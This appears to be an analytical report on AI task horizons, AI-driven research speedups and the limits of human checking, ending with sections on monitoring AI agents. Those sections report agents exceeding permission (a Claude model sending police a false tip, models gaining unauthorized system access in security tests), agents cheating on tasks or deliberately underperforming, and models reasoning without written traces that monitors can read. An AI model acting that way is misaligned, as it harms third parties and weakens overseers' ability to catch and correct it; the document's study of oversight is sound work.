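Forecasters also extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

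A model that gets half of its 12-hour tasks right would save less than half the labour, because someone has to check which ones it got right. Ten of these tasks take 120 hours by hand. If a person spends half an hour instructing the AI on each task and three hours checking the result, the ten tasks take 35 hours. Redoing the five failures takes another 60, so the total is 95 hours, or 21% less than without AI. With six hours of checking per task, the total rises to 125 hours, which is slower than working without AI. Repairing failed attempts instead of starting again would improve these figures, and missed errors would make them worse.

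The result is much better at the 80% horizon. Ten 70-minute tasks take 700 minutes by hand. With AI they take 340 minutes, or 51% less, if each needs 20 minutes of instructing and checking and two have to be redone by hand. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon the more useful figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review. But in Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile if more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, so a 20% failure rate is far too high to skip it.

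The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that continues and the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons is typical, models will reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 13 months after they reach it at 50%. The delay may be only about eight months, because *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 80% horizon is about four times shorter than the 50% horizon. The paper adds that the horizon at the near-perfect reliability needed for unsupervised work is far shorter than either, and much less certain.

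The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

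AI can complete longer tasks when people check and correct its work. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours when businesses sent it a single request. In chats, where users could correct it, the trend line reached 50% only at about 19 hours. Correction may not explain the whole gap, because users also choose which tasks to bring to a chat. To the extent that correction does explain it, the 19-hour figure includes human work.

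METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one new task, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, so a forecast based on such tasks may overstate the labour saved on tasks where a person has to judge the result.

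### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most consequential forecasts concern AI research, because faster research would produce better models, which could speed up research again. AI companies discuss this in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks, and often estimate the speedup by asking staff. In one system card, Anthropic reported that the median estimate among heavy users of its models was a 2x speedup, while a few very high answers raised the mean to more than 3x.

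Such surveys have the same weakness as other self-reports. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers.

Counting the code changes that still involve a person would not show how much labour AI saves either, because it measures changes rather than hours. Suppose people still steer or contribute to 90% of a company's code changes. If each of those changes takes a tenth of the human time it used to and the rest take none, total human time has fallen by 91%. If each takes four fifths, it has fallen by 28%. Such a count would rule out full automation of most coding, but the labour saved could still be almost any amount.

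Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. They estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion.

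Anthropic said publicly in August that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, it put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers must have sped up far more than progress has. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so to double it through methods alone, researchers must find them perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raises this to about 10 times because each new method is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff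 informally report about 12 times.

For a tenfold gain, instructing, checking and rework together could take at most a tenth of the time that the researchers' current work would need by hand. Nobody has published timings that could confirm such a gain, and the estimate is sensitive to the starting speedup. The squaring step alone turns a speedup of 1.4 into 2, and one of 2.9 into more than 8. Kwa's estimate from the amount of code Anthropic produced earlier in the year was only 2.5.

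### Whether the human share of the work shrinks

*The Novelty Bottleneck* presents the case that human judgement limits these gains. Liang divides a job into decisions. Some are routine, and the AI can infer what the person wants. The rest are novel, and the person has to specify the answer. People also check the output and correct errors. Human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the job, under five assumptions:

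- Decisions are roughly independent. If one instruction settled many of them, people would have less to specify.
- A constant share of decisions is novel. In reality an AI can often guess part of what someone wants, which reduces the effort but doesn't remove it.
- A person has to inspect the output in proportion to its length. Automatic tests or formal proofs could do some of this instead.
- The person knows at the outset what the result should be. In exploratory work people find out as they go, which adds to their effort.
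- The AI does not learn during the job. Liang thinks this assumption is the most likely to fail, and that human effort could then grow much more slowly than the job.

The opposing view is that better reliability, automatic tests and AI reviewers will keep reducing the human share. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers Anthropic's roughly doubled speed strong evidence against an early bottleneck. However, he means a bottleneck in computing power for experiments rather than in human checking, and he expects that it could still arise later.

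Liang's simulation can illustrate both views. The table shows the human effort needed for a job with 1,000 decisions. One unit is the effort needed to specify one novel decision, and correcting an error takes two units. The first two agents are Liang's, and the third adapts the second to the opposing view.

| | Weaker agent | Better agent, same novel share | Better agent, smaller novel share |
|---|---|---|---|
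| Novel decisions | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Specifying | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Correcting | 490 | 39 | 10 |
| Total human effort | 840 | 359 | 65 |

The weaker agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, leaving 245 errors for people to correct. The better agent gets 99% and 70% right and catches 80% of its own errors, leaving about 19. Human effort falls by 57% to 359 units, but 300 of those go into specifying what the result should be. Greater accuracy alone cannot bring the total below 300, and a job twice as large takes twice the effort.

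In the last column, the agent is just as accurate but has learned enough about the organization to infer most of what people used to specify. Tests and an AI reviewer also reduce checking from 20 units to 5. Total human effort is 65 units, less than a fifth of the total for the same agent with 300 novel decisions. If the reviewer shared the agent's blind spots and caught only 40% of errors, the total would rise to about 84, so the number of novel decisions matters more than the quality of the AI review.

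Both examples use invented inputs, so neither is evidence. Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows almost directly from the assumptions. The calculation also depends on people finding every remaining error, however little they check, which is least plausible in the last column.

Records from real projects don't yet settle the matter. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes the development of an AI model, analyses 769 task records from 56 people. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. This fits the view that judgement remains with people, but the number of decisions doesn't show how long they took, since a decision can take a minute or a week.

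A better test would give people the same jobs with successive models and separately record the time they spend specifying, checking and correcting. A blinded audit would count the defects they missed, so that a drop in checking time would not be mistaken for progress if more defects got through. If Liang is right, correction time should fall with each model while specification time hardly changes. On the opposing view, all three times should fall without an increase in missed defects. Including jobs of different sizes would show whether doubling the work still doubles the human time.

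A comparison over time would have to use the same jobs, because people take on harder work as AI improves. They could spend as much of their day on novel decisions as before, even if AI had made every old job almost effortless. AI companies could help by regularly reporting the human hours behind each code change and the share of changes that involve a person.

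## Whether people can keep checking as AI output grows

AI can cut the human time behind each report or code change and still increase the total amount of checking, because people then produce more of them. Reviewers keep up only as long as the work fits into their hours:

items produced × share checked × minutes per check ≤ reviewers' minutes

A team's oversight capacity is the amount of AI output it can check to a given standard in a given time. A reviewer with eight hours a week can check 24 items at 20 minutes each. If output triples to 72 items, checking them all the same way takes 24 hours.

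The reviewer could cut each check from 20 minutes to 6 minutes 40 seconds, keep the 20 minutes and check only a third of the items, or share the work with two more reviewers. The software company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers, but not in proportion to its output, and people reviewed a smaller share of the code.

Lijo's model gives a rough idea of the downside of each choice. Suppose that 10% of items contain a fault, and that finding one takes five minutes on average.

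| | Reviewing hours | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 24 items, 20 minutes each | 8 | 2.4 | 0.04 |
| 72 items, 6 min 40 s each | 8 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 24 of 72 items, 20 minutes each | 8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 72 items, 20 minutes each | 24 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

In this model, a reviewer finds more faults by checking every item briefly than by checking a third of the items at length, because the reviewer finds the most faults in the first few minutes on each item. This assumes that the reviewer starts finding faults immediately. If the first five minutes of every check were spent understanding the item, the reviewer would find 28% of the faults with short checks of everything and 32% with long checks of a third. A reviewer who spends less than seven minutes on a complicated code change may find almost none of its faults.

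Extra reviewers are the safest choice if the team can get them. The hours might come from people whose own work AI has made faster, but some people can check less in an hour than others. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes. Gəruslu suggests setting aside fixed periods for reviewing AI output and having senior engineers review code that affects security or a system's structure. Fixed periods protect the reviewers' other work, but they also fix the total time available for checking, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. If output grows, reviewers then have to check a smaller share of it or spend less time on each check.

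### Faster drafts and longer waits

A team can have enough hours on average for its work and still keep people waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show how AI can lengthen the wait while reducing the average time per task.

In their example, a task takes a team one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, someone spends half an hour reviewing a draft, and in 85% of cases nothing more is needed. In the other 15%, the reviewer misses an error and the task comes back to the same team, which spends an average of 2 hours 20 minutes more on it. With AI, the average task takes 51 minutes of human time, 15% less than by hand.

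If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before the team starts on one is:

average wait = [load ÷ (1 − load)] × [(1 + variability) ÷ 2] × average time per task

Load is the share of the team's time that the work takes up. Variability is the variance of the task times divided by the square of their average, which is 0.10 by hand and 1.25 with AI. The occasional long repair holds up everything behind it, which is why variability matters as well as the average. The formula gives these results for a team that works on one task at a time:

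| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Wait plus work by hand | Wait plus work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 min | 20 min | 74 min | 71 min |
| 0.6 | 50 min | 60 min | 110 min | 111 min |
| 0.9 | 297 min | 187 min | 357 min | 238 min |

AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour and shortens it above that rate, because a team close to its limit gains a lot from any time saved. Bartolucci and Vivo emphasize waiting time, but when the time spent on the work itself is included, AI makes almost no difference in the middle row and helps in the other two. Their example is therefore weaker evidence that AI slows the workflow than the waiting times alone suggest.

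Errors that were rarer but took longer to repair would be worse. Suppose only 5% of tasks came back, but each took seven hours to repair. The average would still be 51 minutes, and a manager tracking only that figure would see the same 15% saving. But with one task arriving every two hours, a task would take 131 minutes from arrival to completion, compared with 93 by hand.

The comparison also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of tasks. If AI doubled the arrival rate in the original example, from one task every two hours to one an hour, the average wait would rise from 33 minutes by hand to more than five hours with AI. If AI tripled the rate, the tasks would need about 77 minutes of attention for every hour the team had, and the backlog would grow without limit.

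AI can let an overloaded team keep up only if reviewing and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand, and if the team uses AI for enough of its tasks. In the example, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour can't keep up by hand, but can if it uses AI for more than 61% of them. At 1.2 tasks an hour, using AI for everything is not enough. These figures are illustrative. To get its own, a company would have to track tasks after handover, because if customers or another department deal with the errors, the team's records will make AI look better than it is.

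### Work that others rely on before anyone has checked it

Verification debt is checking that people postpone while already relying on the result. According to *Managing Verification Debt*, a researcher can leave an AI's speculative idea unchecked for months without harm as long as everyone treats it as speculation. The debt begins when the idea shapes an experiment or supports another claim. Each further step that depends on the idea then makes an error more damaging and the original reasoning harder to reconstruct.

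The reviewer who checks 24 of 72 items each week leaves 48 unchecked, which would take 16 hours to check. After ten weeks the backlog is 160 hours, or 20 weeks of the reviewer's capacity. If colleagues have built on only a quarter of the unchecked items, checking those would take 40 hours, and the reviewer should probably start with them.

This requires knowing what depends on what. *Managing Verification Debt* proposes a shared map that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests, and records who has checked it. Before the project moves to its next stage, a named person either has the important claims checked or explicitly accepts the risk of leaving them unchecked. If a test later contradicts a claim, everything that depends on it goes back for review. AI could draft the map, but people would have to confirm the links, which would take up some of their limited time for checking.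 The paper is a commentary that argues for the method but doesn't measure whether it saves time.

### Samples and risk ratings

Checking a random sample is a good way to find out how often AI output is wrong, because the sample needn't grow with the output. The 352 clean checks that Lijo's worker needs before stopping are enough whether the AI has written ten thousand drafts or a million. The worker has to start again when the model or the type of task changes.

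But checking a sample doesn't correct errors in the items outside it. At an error rate of 0.5%, a million drafts contain 5,000 faulty ones. Sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters, because showing that something happens less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 checks with no occurrences.

Reviewers can find more faults in the same time by starting with the items that look risky, such as an unfamiliar request or a draft with vague citations. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a reviewer should do this when time spent on one draft delays all the others:

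lowest risk worth checking = cost of a minute of reviewing × mean time to find a fault ÷ cost of a missed error

This is close to Lijo's threshold, except that it also counts the time other people spend waiting while someone checks, which is greater when the queue is long. If each minute of checking uses three minutes in total, including that waiting, the threshold roughly triples.

The rule therefore loosens when the team is busy. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common, reviewing them lengthens the queue, and the threshold for checking rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. The reviewer now lets through a draft with a 20% chance of error that they would have checked before. Over-trust can also make people check too little, but it isn't the cause here because this reviewer knows the risks exactly. Managers who want the same standard in busy weeks have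 to provide more reviewing hours or accept a longer queue.

Someone also has to recognize a risk before rating it, which can be much of the work, as it is for curl's maintainers. A team that checks only high-risk items never learns how many errors the others contain, so it also needs to check a few of those at random.

### AI reviewers and false alarms

AI can read far more than people can. In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did), many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read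 them all.

METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse the material. It warned that its "often-unreliable AI agents" may have made errors nobody caught, and that one model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on transcripts that people had already labelled. Reviewers that caught more misbehavior also raised more false alarms. When set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent deliberately underperformed.

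Even at those rates, most alarms will be false if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the AI reviewer catches 80 of them but also flags 4,995 harmless ones. At 20 minutes each, people would need about 1,700 hours to check the alarms, compared with 33,000 to check every transcript. That saves 95% of the time, but only one alarm in 63 is real, and the reviewer misses 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet when nearly every case has to be caught. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues similarly complained that AI code reviews often missed important issues.

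Better tools could shorten each human check. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software that uses AI to divide a long transcript into labelled phases and links each label to the passage behind it, so a person can check the AI's interpretation without reading everything. The paper applies the software to an evaluation in which agents doing AI research generated almost 13 million tokens. The analysis showed that the agents had worked mostly on routine operations and writing papers, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses. The AI's labels can still be wrong, and evaluators can get different results by setting up the analysis differently.

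### Proofs that a computer can check

Some results need very little human checking, however long they took to find. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns functions that take several numbers and return just as many, using only addition and multiplication. It predicted that if such a function's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the function, is the same everywhere and not zero, then another function of the same kind can undo the original.

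By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A computer can check such a counterexample with two short calculations. The first confirms that the Jacobian determinant is constant, and the second confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

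Most theorems have no such shortcut, because their proofs are long arguments. But if a person or an AI writes such a proof in a formal language such as Lean, software can check that every step follows from the previous ones. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, and that the main result has a Lean proof.

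With a Lean proof, human checking no longer grows with the length of the argument. But a person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because Lean can't check whether they match what the mathematician intended. The same problem occurs when programmers prove that software is correct. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

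*Managing Verification Debt* makes this point about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People also have to work out what such a result adds to mathematical understanding. Mathematicians were still working through the long manuscript when, a month later, OpenAI released more than 700 others covering 372 families of problems. These had reached different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some. If reading a formal statement takes two hours and checking a manuscript by hand takes 40, then checking 700 manuscripts takes 1,400 hours with formal proofs and 28,000 without them.

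Few other kinds of work can benefit as much from automated checking. A computer can confirm that the figures in a memo add up, but no one can express in the proof language Lean the claim that the company should follow the memo's recommendation.

### Overseeing what AI agents do

People who oversee AI agents have to check how the agents behave as well as what they produce. Developers usually have a second AI model monitor an agent by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. When the monitor raises an alarm, the written reasoning also helps the person investigating it, much as a colleague's explanation helps a code reviewer.

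The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models, finds that models are getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One reason checking may become harder is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems to answer without any written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was an estimated time of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI's researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, according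 to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026).

A reviewer who sees only an answer or a list of actions must reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If that raised the time per check from 20 minutes to an hour, a reviewer with eight hours a week could check 8 items instead of 24. Nobody has published such timings, and AISI's mathematics test doesn't show how often agents leave out their reasoning in ordinary work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a harmful action would take a lot of reasoning or be hard to hide.

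Even a complete record helps only if somebody looks at it in time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, Claude submitted a tip form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

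Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months after Claude sent it, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police had not known about it until then.

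Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The spam filter is part of the reason. If the message had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic noticed. Requiring a person's approval before an AI submits a form to a real organization would take far less attention than reading every transcript afterwards, although people who approve hundreds of harmless forms may stop reading them.

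The number of transcripts makes it hard to detect incidents afterward. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, Anthropic used AI agents to search for similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth incident. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR.

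Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. People could not have done this review, since even at one minute per transcript it would have taken 153,000 hours. Random sampling would not have worked either. If each of the four incidents was in a single transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

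The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search can find every known case and still miss unfamiliar ones. Anthropic could test this by having a separate team hide new examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. People would then need to check only those examples and a sample of the alarms, which they could do within their working hours.
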